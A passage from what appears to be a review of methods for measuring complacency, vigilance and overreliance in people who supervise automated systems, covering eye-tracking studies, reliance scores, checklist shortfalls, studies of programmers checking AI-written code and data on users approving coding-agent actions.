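These measures respond to several states. McWilliams and Ward note that some studies link more frequent and longer blinks to passive fatigue, while others link them to mind-wandering. In one automated driving study, people who blinked more also reported more mind-wandering, but the researchers attributed the blinks to passive fatigue. Ordinary sleepiness also raises PERCLOS. McWilliams and Ward recommend asking drivers how sleepy they are, since a high score from someone who doesn't feel sleepy is more likely to reflect underload.

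Heart rate might distinguish two of these states. Studies outside automated driving have linked mind-wandering to a higher heart rate, whereas people using partial automation often have a lower one. But these findings come from different people doing different tasks, so they are only a lead for further research.

### Telling disengagement from low vigilance

Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, used eye tracking to try to distinguish reduced vigilance from task disengagement, a reduction in the mental resources that someone gives to a task. They expected vigilance to fall with time on the task, and disengagement to occur when people had to wait a long time for something to do.

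Twelve volunteers aged 24 to 31 watched a simplified cockpit display of altitude, speed, heading and flap position. The values wavered constantly, and from time to time the autopilot made a larger change to one of them, which lasted three seconds. Each large change was supposed to go in the same direction as the previous one, even if that had affected a different value. Participants pressed one key if the autopilot followed this rule and another if it made an error. For example, if altitude had gone up and speed then went down, that was an error.

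The delay between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. Short delays were the most common, so that participants would not become more certain that a change was coming the longer they waited. Greater certainty would have sped up their reactions and could have hidden any disengagement. The session lasted about 90 minutes, with a short break in the middle. For the main analysis, Ficarella and colleagues used the four seconds before each change, when only the background was moving and nothing in particular drew the eyes.

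People reacted more slowly after longer delays. The difference between the shortest and longest delays was about a quarter of a second, if the published coefficient is in seconds, as it appears to be. Accuracy averaged 90% and did not clearly change with the delay or the time on the task.

The table shows the main eye movement results, with Gouraud and colleagues' results for mind-wandering in the last row. The percentages in the first two rows come from the regression coefficients. They compare the shortest delay with the longest, and the first tenth of the session with the last.

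| What changed | Saccades | Fixations | Blinks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer delay | 10% fewer | 9% fewer, with 3% more time spent fixating | 17% fewer | Ficarella and colleagues |
| More time on the task | No clear change | Same number, with 6% less time spent fixating | 64% more | Ficarella and colleagues |
| Thoughts unrelated to the task | No clear change | No clear change | 38% more | Gouraud and colleagues |

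Blinks also took up more time later in the session, and eyelids opened about 2% less. Ficarella and colleagues concluded that the two states produce different eye behavior: disengaged people scan the display less, with fewer but longer fixations, while people with low vigilance blink more and for longer.

The experiment shows that waiting and time on the task affect the eyes differently, which is useful because most earlier studies let the two vary together. It is less clear that the results are signatures of disengagement and low vigilance.

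Ficarella and colleagues assumed that longer delays caused disengagement and did not measure it separately, for example with thought probes. Reactions may also have slowed because participants had to remember the direction of the last change, and a longer delay meant remembering it for longer. Ficarella and colleagues also note that people may have become less ready to press a key.

The evidence for low vigilance is also incomplete. A vigilance decrement is a decline in performance, but reactions did not slow over the 90 minutes and may have become slightly faster, perhaps because of the break. The main evidence that vigilance fell is that people blinked more, which tired or dry eyes could also have caused. The eyelid result became uncertain when the analysis allowed for people changing at different rates, which is not surprising with only 12 participants.

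The opposite trends in fixation time may also be weaker evidence than they seem. Ficarella and colleagues measured the total time spent fixating within a four-second window. People can't fixate while blinking, so more blinking could have reduced the total even if they were looking at the display in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that blinks may account for some of the change.

The results also do not fit well with those from the drone experiment, which came from the same French aerospace laboratory and used the same model of eye tracker. Ficarella and colleagues suggest that disengagement could involve mind-wandering. But when Gouraud and colleagues asked people what they were thinking about, those with unrelated thoughts blinked more and had smaller pupils, while their saccades and fixations did not clearly differ. Under the 2026 signatures, they would have been classified as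 low in vigilance instead of disengaged.

Ficarella and colleagues also tested whether eye data could predict how quickly someone would react. For each participant, they trained a statistical classifier on 80% of the responses and tested it on the rest, repeating this 1,000 times with new random splits. The classifier was right at most 56% of the time, which is reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing, but a warning system based on it would be wrong at least 44% of the time. The task was also easier than it would be in a cockpit, because the researchers had left out medium-speed responses.

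The analysis excluded the roughly 10% of trials in which participants gave no answer, so the 90% accuracy figure covers only the answers they gave. It leaves out the changes that people missed altogether, which are important for studying complacency.

The experiment did not vary complacency, either. Participants had to judge every change, so they could not leave the autopilot unchecked, and nobody recorded how reliable they thought it was. A complacent supervisor's eye movements might resemble those of a disengaged supervisor, a tired one, or neither.

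### Different causes, different remedies

Two operators in a control room might both be supposed to check a panel every 30 seconds, but check it every 90 seconds and miss the same fault. The first is near the end of a night shift and knows that the system fails about once a week. The second is well rested but believes that the system never fails. Telling the first operator the failure rate wouldn't help, because they already know it. Giving the second a break wouldn't make them check the panel more often, because they would still believe that the system never fails.

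The obvious remedies for a tired operator are rest and a better-designed job, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that breaks at least partly restore vigilance. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* explains that people whose mental resources have run out should need rest, whereas people who are bored should do better with a reward or a more engaging task. Rewards do help, but in one study Hemmerich and colleagues cite, the improvement was brief.

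Sharpe and colleagues argue that human attention may have biological limits that training and motivation can extend only modestly, and that employers should rely on rotating staff, scheduling breaks and redesigning jobs. They acknowledge that the evidence does not settle whether the limits are fixed. They also complain that the field has no agreed standard, based on vigilance research, for how long someone should monitor without a break, and this practical point is easier to accept.

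A complacent operator needs a more accurate idea of when the system fails. Instructions may not be enough, since the Swedish test drivers who hit an obstacle had been told that the car might not avoid one. Letting people experience failures safely in training may work better.

The same person may need both kinds of help. Gouraud and colleagues' 2017 review cites an analysis of incident reports in which 77% of cases of suspected over-reliance also involved a probable failure of vigilance. The review suggests that complacency may free attention for unrelated thoughts, but leaves open whether mind-wandering sometimes comes first and makes people more complacent. Fatigue can also lead to distraction. According to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, drivers whose vigilance has declined are likely to turn to other tasks.

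How an operator responds to a remedy is some evidence of what was wrong. If they check the panel properly again after a 20-minute break, tiredness or boredom is the more likely explanation. The response to a staged failure is harder to interpret, because the failure can both correct a mistaken belief about the automation and wake the operator up.

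## Following and checking a machine's advice

Many machines give advice and leave the decision to a person. A plant operator gets a fault diagnosis, a doctor a suggested treatment, and a programmer finished code. Researchers can log whether the person followed the advice and whether they checked it first. With AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, they can also log which steps the person approved.

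Logs of whether people follow or check a machine's advice seem to measure overreliance more directly than gaze records do, since the worry is that people will follow bad advice. But people also follow advice because it is good, because they had already reached the same answer, or because checking would take more effort than it is worth.

### Ninety-eight agreements in a hundred

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of decisions that match the system's advice.

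Suppose Ana makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with an aid that is right in 90 of them. Of the aid's ten errors, Ana would have got six right on her own, and she follows the aid in four of those six. She would have made the other four errors without any help. If she accepts all of the good advice, she and the aid differ only in the two cases where she rejected a wrong answer, so

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{98}{100} = 98\%, \qquad \text{overreliance} = \frac{4}{6} \approx 67\%.$$

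In two-thirds of the cases where Ana was right and the aid was wrong, she switched to the aid's answer. Her agreement fraction of 98% barely reflects this, since accepting everything would score 100% and catching all six avoidable errors would score 94%. Someone who rejected two of the aid's correct answers and none of its wrong ones would also score 98%, but would get 88 decisions right to Ana's 92.

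The 67% figure comes from only six cases, so Ana's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 96%. A better aid produces fewer of these cases, so a researcher has to wait longer for them.

### Asking for a first answer

Ana's overreliance score requires knowing what she would have decided without the aid. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, find this out by asking. They borrowed a procedure from research on human advisers, in which the person answers, sees the advice and then answers again. They leave out cases where the first answer already matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the advice or on themselves. The other cases give two scores, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

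$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after good advice}}{\text{wrong first answers followed by good advice}},$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept despite bad advice}}{\text{right first answers followed by bad advice}}.$$

Someone who always tells good advice from bad scores 1 on both. Ana's overreliance is 1 minus her RSR. To work out her RAIR, suppose her first answers were as follows:

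| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ana right at first | 70 | 6 |
| Ana wrong at first | 20 | 4 |

She accepted all 20 corrections, so her RAIR is 100%, while her RSR is 2 out of 6, or 33%.

Two other measures also use a first answer but ignore whether the advice was right. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the machine's answer, which for Ana is 24 out of 26, or 92%. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

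$$\text{WoA} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5, because they moved halfway towards the advice. Weight of advice measures how far a person relied on the machine, but it cannot show that they relied on it too much.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their two scores with 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and the others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. RAIR was 30% without highlights and 39% with them, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. RSR was 72% without highlights and hardly changed with them. The main problem in both groups was underreliance, since people rejected most of the advice that would have corrected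 them.

Separate scores are useful because an improvement in one can hide a decline in the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted more good corrections when explanations included examples than when they only highlighted features. But people who saw examples also kept fewer of their own right answers than people who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people were no better at rejecting wrong advice. They overrode 40.0% of it without explanations and 37.7% with them. Someone who saw only the overall score might have concluded that explanations reduce overreliance.

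### Problems with the first answer

Asking people to answer before they see the machine's advice changes the task. Having worked through the problem alone, they may examine the advice more critically or stick to the answer they have just given. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain why their participants accepted so few corrections. They suggest predicting each person's first answer from a model of how people answer unaided, which would leave the task unchanged but replace a real answer with an estimate. Asking for a first answer is also impractical in most jobs, because people don't have time to do everything twice.

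The scores also depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, although people had to decide whether to follow it before they knew that. The hotel-review AI was normally right 86% of the time, compared with about 55% for people working alone, so anyone who couldn't spot its mistakes would normally do well to follow it every time. But the researchers had picked reviews on which it was right only half the time, and anyone who always followed it would have had an RSR of zero. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) criticises this kind of scoring as "outcome-graded" and favours judging reliance by how well the person and the AI could each be expected to do.

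Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance appropriate when the person with the AI does better than either would alone. Ana meets this threshold, getting 92 decisions right compared with 76 alone and 90 for the aid. Her reliance is therefore appropriate overall, even though she overrelies on the aid in most of the cases where she could have caught its errors. A paper that reports only one of these results can easily mislead readers.

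### Too much reliance, or reliance on the wrong cases

People can lose out by following a machine too often, or by following it about the right amount but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure the two separately. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from their own:

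$$\gamma = P(\text{final answer} = \text{AI's answer} \mid \text{AI's answer} \neq \text{own first answer}).$$

They then compare four average scores:

- $R_\varnothing$ is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better on average.
- $R$ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees each case and both answers, and chooses the answer more likely to be right.
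- $R^m$ is the score of the same ideal decision-maker when forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- $B$ is the score the real person achieved.

The possible gain from combining the person and the AI is $\Delta = R - R_\varnothing$, and the losses are

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}.$$

Suppose that details of each case always reveal who is right when Ana and the aid disagree. An ideal decision-maker would then get 96 of the 100 cases right and miss only the four that both got wrong. The best fixed policy, always following the aid, gets 90, so $\Delta$ is 6 cases. Ben starts with the same first answers as Ana but uses the advice differently:

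| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Good corrections accepted | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Bad advice accepted over a right first answer | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Reliance level (ideal: 77%) | 92% | 77% |
| Decisions right | 92 | 88 |
| Reliance loss | 0.67 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 0 | 1.33 |

Ana and Ben have the same RSR, but Ana follows the aid too often, while Ben follows it as often as he should. Telling Ben to trust it less would therefore not address his problem. He needs help recognising which cases the aid gets wrong.

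The result changes if nothing about a case shows whether Ana or the aid is right. The aid is right in 20 of the 26 disagreements, so the best policy would be to follow it every time. Ana followed it in 24, so she would be relying on it slightly too little. (Her two rejections were both right, which would happen only about 5% of the time if she had chosen them at random.) The ideal decision-maker could do no better than always follow the aid, so $\Delta$ would be zero and neither loss could be calculated. Whether Ana overrelies therefore depends on what she could have noticed, which the log of her decisions doesn't record.

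In real tasks, researchers have to estimate the ideal. No two hotel reviews are identical, for example, so no one can count how often the AI is right about reviews exactly like a given one. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by assuming a perfect observer could have foreseen the outcomes in the data, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases. They reanalysed three earlier experiments using the upper limit, which is a harder standard than anyone could meet, but report that the lower limit led to the same conclusions.

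One of these experiments used law-school admission questions. Its researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Measuring only how often people agreed with the AI might have prompted efforts to lower their trust, which would have missed the main problem.

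In another experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who committed to a prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's prediction immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer to measure overreliance may therefore reduce that overreliance.

Guo and colleagues note that discrimination loss can arise from misjudging the AI or from misjudging oneself. Discrimination loss also doesn't show whether Ben looked for signs of an error. He might have accepted bad advice without examining the case, or examined it carefully and reached the wrong conclusion. Only the first would be complacency, and telling the two apart requires a record of what he checked.

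### A list of what to check

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey made such a record in 2008. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated life-support system that ran by itself, and had to step in whenever something went wrong. An automated aid diagnosed each fault and recommended what to do. Participants could open the system's data to verify the diagnosis, and the researchers knew exactly which items each diagnosis required. They measured complacency as the shortfall from that list. In symbols,

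$$\text{shortfall} = 1 - \frac{\text{necessary items opened}}{\text{necessary items}}.$$

If a diagnosis needs eight readings to confirm it and the operator opens six, the shortfall is 25%.

The researchers also varied the training by letting some participants experience the aid failing during practice and only telling others that it might. All groups opened less data than they needed to, but the shortfall was smaller among those who had experienced failures. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it. They tended to have checked the least, but many participants who rejected the diagnosis had also skipped some checks.

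This is among the best measures of complacency. It compares behaviour with an explicit standard, and researchers can calculate it even when the aid is right, which avoids circularity. It also reveals a shortfall in people who happened to make no mistakes. The 21% figure is less certain because it represents five people, and the rate among similar operators could plausibly be from 7% to 42%.

The list is also a demanding standard, because even the best supervisor might not check everything on it. An operator who skips two of eight readings because they almost never matter has a shortfall of 25% but may be making no mistake. The effect of training is easier to interpret, because both groups had the same list and the same workload.

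*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a follow-up by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, suggests that people form separate beliefs about each of an aid's functions. The aid raised an alarm when something went wrong and diagnosed the fault. Of the 24 participants, some experienced missed alarms in training and others were only told that failures might occur. Experiencing missed alarms made people check more for faults when no alarm sounded and overlook fewer of them. It did not make them verify diagnoses more carefully or follow fewer wrong ones. This is some evidence for complacency over tiredness, because a general lack of alertness should affect both kinds of checking.

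Experiencing failures is therefore not a general cure. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* goes further, concluding that practice alone cannot overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two positions are compatible because the training in 2008 reduced the shortfall without removing it.

Later experiments also found people who opened every item on the list and still followed the wrong diagnosis. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) identified three ways people end up following wrong advice. Some check too little, some see data that contradicts the aid and discount it, and some look at the data without taking it in, much like the drivers who hit an obstacle in plain view. Only the first group is complacent, if complacency means checking too little. The other two show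 automation bias despite a perfect score for checking, so neither opening the right screen nor looking at the right gauge proves that someone checked properly.

### Advice in the form of a conversation

These methods work best when the advice is a single answer that is either right or wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* argues that they fail with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A user choosing between two options might get arguments for both. If they accept the chatbot's reasoning but choose the option it advised against, it isn't clear whether they relied on the chatbot. They may also exchange dozens of messages with it, and early suggestions may affect how they think about the problem long before they decide. In that case, there is no first answer formed without the chatbot's influence to compare with the last one.

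*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* proposes several replacement measures. For writing, researchers could count the edits between the user's draft and the final version, or compare their meaning sentence by sentence. They could track how much the user adopts from one message to the next. They could also plant errors and record how often users click on sources or ask follow-up questions. But adopting text is not necessarily overreliance, because someone who keeps every word of a correct, well-written paragraph may have read it carefully.

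For tasks with no correct answer, such as career advice, the same paper proposes judging reliance by outcomes. People would count as overreliant if they relied on the chatbot and did not get the result they wanted. This has the same problem as missed failures, because people would be classed as overreliant if they took sensible advice and were unlucky, but not if they took reckless advice that happened to work.

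The paper also uses three language models to label 1,339 reports from a database of AI incidents by whether each involved overreliance, defined as relying on AI "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". Analysts did something similar with pilots' reports in the 1970s. Both methods are limited because the labeler already knows that something went wrong when deciding what would have been adequate.

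### Checks that missed the fault

Programming is one area where researchers still have a firm standard, since they can test whether code does what it should. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, with a comment pointing out the problem, and in the other two contained a "silent" defect that the tests did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions, so a pass did not guarantee correct code.

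Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results. The researchers traced what people did in each case, and the 43 failures break down as follows:

| How far the person got | Defects left in |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the required tests | 6 |
| General checks only, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant requirement, but not the faulty one | 5 |
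| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

An approval log would show that 43 people accepted bad code, while a log of whether they did any extra checking would count 37 of those cases as good supervision. Neither log would describe the supervision well. In one task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example, or asking the agent in general terms to check its own work, might not have revealed the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should then have been zero.

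Participants were about as confident when they missed a silent defect as when they fixed it, so their confidence is not good evidence of complacency. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. Skill probably mattered a great deal. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. A beginner may check as much as they know how to and still miss a defect. The stakes were also low, and one participant said the tasks had not seemed worth more effort.

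After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, although the share of cases with some extra checking stayed at about 91%. Their checks had become more effective, which counting them would not have shown. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

Other signals were also unreliable. People who fixed a defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't, probably because they were reading and thinking. Someone judging by an activity log could therefore easily mistake careful supervisors for idle ones. Eye movements differed overall between tasks in which people fixed the defect and tasks in which they missed it, but among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, some of these differences disappeared and one reversed.

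A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

### More approval, more interruption

The makers of AI agents have far more data than any laboratory, but know much less about each case. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, the agent asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

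Taken alone, this looks like growing complacency, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work the agent does between the user's messages. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving every step to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users intervene only slightly more often.

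At least four things could make approval rise with experience:

- Complacency: users assume without good reason that the agent's actions are safe, and stop reading them.
- Learning: users find out which actions are safe. Someone who has approved 1,000 harmless commands of one kind has good evidence that no more than about 0.3% of such commands are harmful.
- Prompt fatigue: users get so many requests that they click "approve" without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". It can happen to people who know perfectly well that the agent makes mistakes.
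- A different way of supervising: users stop approving single steps and instead review the plan, watch the agent work or test the finished code.

The rise in interruptions is consistent with the last of these, but it doesn't show that experienced users are watching more closely. Suppose people always interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand, since they can simply refuse a step they dislike, and 21% when the agent runs freely. If 20% of turns run freely, the overall rate is

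$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 21\% = 5\%,$$

and if 40% do, it is

$$0.6 \times 1\% + 0.4 \times 21\% = 9\%.$$

These invented rates reproduce both of Anthropic's figures without anyone becoming more or less attentive in either mode. Users also interrupted for different reasons. In 32% of cases they were supplying missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

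The experienced users may also have differed from other users to begin with. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the figures appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users might have preferred automatic approval even when they were new. Better agents could also justify less supervision. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

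Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed. This difference makes it unlikely that users accept whatever the agent puts in front of them. It does not show that they read plans more carefully than commands, because people can reject a harmless plan as a matter of taste. The 97% approval rate is also not necessarily too high. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

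To test whether people read approval requests, Anthropic had a research company study 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request changed to a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check, but a planted error still gives much better evidence about human review than an approval rate.

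Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Prompt fatigue, growing complacency, or learning that requests in this test were almost always harmless would each produce this decline. But none of these can explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even at the start. Some may not have understood what the commands would do, and others may have seen no harm in approving them because they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk.

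## What a valid objective measure would need to show

No existing method shows both that someone checked an automated system too little and that an unjustified assumption was the reason. The problems with existing methods suggest eight requirements for a better one:

1. It compares checking with a standard that the researchers stated beforehand.
2. It records checking itself, not just whether the person caught a failure.
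3. It compares each person with the same person working without automation.
4. It does not merely register tiredness, workload, lack of skill or failures that are hard to see.
5. The score changes when the person's belief about the machine's reliability changes.
6. The score predicts who will miss failures later.
7. The same person gets similar scores on different occasions, unless something has happened to change how they supervise.
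8. It works over weeks of ordinary use, with failures as rare as they really are.

A measure of overreliance could do without the requirement about belief, because people can knowingly depend on a machine too much.

### A standard set beforehand

A researcher who picks the standard after seeing the results can reach almost any conclusion. To test a standard, researchers could tell several experts the machine's failure rate, the consequences of missing a failure and the supervisor's other duties, then see whether the experts independently arrive at similar figures.

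Computer models of attention can help where a simple formula for the optimal looking rate leaves too much out. Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025), in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, simulated a driver who divides attention between the road and a search task on a screen in the car. The longer the driver looks at the screen, the less certain they are about what is happening on the road, until looking up becomes worth more than continuing the search. Like real drivers, the simulated driver takes longer glances at the screen when the car keeps itself in its lane, so longer glances can be a sensible response to automation.

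This model is not yet a standard for safe supervision, because it finds the best strategy for a driver with given aims and abilities, which Jokinen and colleagues point out may not be the safest one. It also represents trust as a greater tolerance of uncertainty when the automation is on. Anyone using it to judge drivers would assume that this much trust is justified, which is the point in dispute. They would first have to replace the simulated driver's trust with the car's actual failure rate, and the driver's aims with ones that include avoiding harm to other people.

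### Checking, apart from its result

Scores based on missed failures depend partly on luck. An easy test for this fault is to apply the measure to a session in which nothing goes wrong. If it gives no score, or gives everyone a perfect score, it does not measure checking.

People can look at a display without taking it in, so the record should also include a response that depends on what they saw. For example, an operator might have to open a screen and type in the reading it shows. This makes each check slower, so the standard would have to allow for the extra time.

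### The same person without automation

Some people rarely look at a gauge even when they run the whole system by hand. To find out what automation changed, a researcher needs to watch the same person do the same job without it.

A similar comparison can show whether people add anything to a machine's judgement. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose testing people on faulty and sound cases with and without an automated checker, and testing the checker alone. They use the sensitivity $d'$ from signal detection theory, and assume that the person and the checker provide independent evidence. In that case the squares add up:

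$$d'^2_{\text{together}} = d'^2_{\text{person}} + d'^2_{\text{checker}}.$$

Suppose that a reviewer working alone catches 50% of faults and wrongly rejects 5% of sound cases, which gives a $d'$ of 1.645. The checker alone has a $d'$ of 2.5. Together they should reach

$$\sqrt{1.645^2 + 2.5^2} \approx 2.99,$$

which means catching about 91% of faults with the same rate of false alarms. If the reviewer and checker catch only 80% between them, their joint $d'$ is about 2.5, so they do no better than the checker by itself.

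The reviewer may have deferred to the checker, but Gan and Gan note that the same shortfall can occur because the reviewer and the checker detect the same things. Small tests are also imprecise. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of $d'$ is about 0.25, so even the large gap in this example would barely be distinguishable from chance.

The baseline may also change over time. Gan and Gan describe an observational study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. After their hospitals introduced AI assistance, the detection rate in procedures done without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other things, such as the mix of patients, may have changed at the same time. But if unaided skill does decline, a comparison with people's current unaided performance will understate the effect of automation. Researchers should measure the baseline before people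 get used to the automation, and again later.

Comparing people with themselves also makes self-reports more useful. Sixteen of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed one hidden defect and missed another. On a five-point scale, they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough in the task where they fixed the defect. But people who generally gave themselves higher ratings did not check more than others. A single rating of 4 is therefore weak evidence of how thoroughly someone checked, though a drop from their usual 4 to a 3 may indicate that they checked less.

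### Changing one cause at a time

A measure specific to complacency should respond to changes in what people believe about the machine, and much less to changes in how tired or busy they are. Researchers can test this by varying these beliefs, fatigue and workload one at a time. The table shows the results to expect under each explanation for missed failures.

| Why the person misses failures | After a rest break | After losing their other duties | After experiencing failures safely |
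|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Little change | More checking, because looking no longer interrupts other work | More checking, which lasts |
| Tiredness | More checking for a while | Unclear: less effort, but more monotony | More checking briefly, because the surprise wakes them up |
| Boredom | More checking for a while | No change, or less checking | More checking briefly |
| Overload | A short improvement at most | More checking | Little change, or more checking at the expense of other duties |
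| Lack of skill | No change | Little change | Similar checking, but better recognition of faults |
| Failures that are hard to see | No change | Little change | Similar checking, perhaps in better places |

Complacency, overload and drowsiness share several predictions. Removing other duties should help a complacent supervisor as well as an overloaded one, as the 1993 gauge experiments suggest. Experiencing an automation failure might help almost anyone. To find out whether the failure corrected a belief or only made people more alert, researchers could expose another group to an equally startling event unrelated to the automation, such as a fire alarm test. A drowsy supervisor should improve after either event, but a complacent one should improve only after the failure.

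If a rest break makes no difference to performance, that is weak evidence of complacency, because the person may not have been tired. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, had airport security officers examine X-ray images for an hour. Some took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and others worked straight through, but both groups maintained their performance. In a four-month field study at an airport, screeners' detection rates fell with time on the task only when they examined many images per minute. Tiredness and workload can evidently combine, so an experiment that varies only one of them may find no effect.

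Buser also found that time on the task changed screeners' tendency to call a bag dangerous more than their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones. Researchers therefore need to record false alarms as well as misses, whatever they manipulate.

Researchers should also check that a break or a long session changed how tired people were, but this is hard to do. In *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), a breathing belt gave the clearest signs of fatigue, while the length of drivers' blinks was not sensitive to it. Ficarella and colleagues, by contrast, had treated more frequent and longer blinks as a sign of low vigilance. Researchers who relied on blink length alone might wrongly conclude that people were not tired.

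### Crossing reliability, time and competing work

One experiment could vary three causes together. Participants first practise with an automated system that either catches every fault or misses many of them. The researchers then tell everyone that the main session uses a new version, the same for all participants, and that practice is no guide to how reliable it will be. Anyone who checks the new version less because the practice system caught every fault is assuming that the new one is reliable too, which the instructions gave them no reason to do.

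In the main session, half of each practice group only supervises the system and the other half also has other work. The researchers compare the first 20 minutes with a period an hour and a half later. They record which readings people take and calculate how far these fall short of a standard. The standard is lower for people with other work, because each look interrupts that work.

The results might look like this, though these figures are invented and real ones would be less tidy:

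| Average shortfall in checking | Unreliable practice system | Reliable practice system |
|---|---|---|
| No other work, early | 5% | 5% |
| No other work, late | 15% | 15% |
| Other work, early | 10% | 30% |
| Other work, late | 20% | 40% |

Participants check 10 percentage points less later in the session, whichever system they practised with, which suggests tiredness or boredom. Other work adds 5 points to the shortfall among those who practised with the unreliable system, probably because they are busy. Practising with a reliable system adds 20 points, but only for those with other work, as would be expected from complacency. The 40% shortfall in the last row is therefore the sum of 5 points that everyone shows, 10 from time, 5 from workload and 20 from the belief carried over from practice.

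Before the main session, the researchers could ask people how often they expect the new version to fail. If complacency explains the 20 points, people who practised with the reliable system should expect fewer failures, and those who expect the fewest should check the least. The question might make people more careful, so the researchers should ask only half the participants. They might ask again later, since Kohn and colleagues note that trust changes during an interaction and that occasional ratings capture these changes poorly.

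This experiment would need more people than most studies of complacency have had. If individuals' shortfalls have a standard deviation of 20 points, it would need about 125 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference in the effect of practice between people with and without other work. Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment had 24. Even with enough participants, the result would apply to groups rather than to any particular person.

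### How many failures to plant

Real failures are usually too rare to test anyone, so researchers and employers plant artificial ones. A handful of planted failures reveals very little about one person. Suppose a supervisor catches 3 out of 10. The limits of the 95% interval for their true catch rate are the values $p_L$ and $p_U$ that satisfy

$$P(\text{3 or more caught} \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(\text{3 or fewer caught} \mid p_U) = 0.025.$$

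If a supervisor catches 3 out of 10 automation failures, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 7% to 65%. They might miss nearly every failure or catch almost two in three. If they catch 30 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 21% to 40%.

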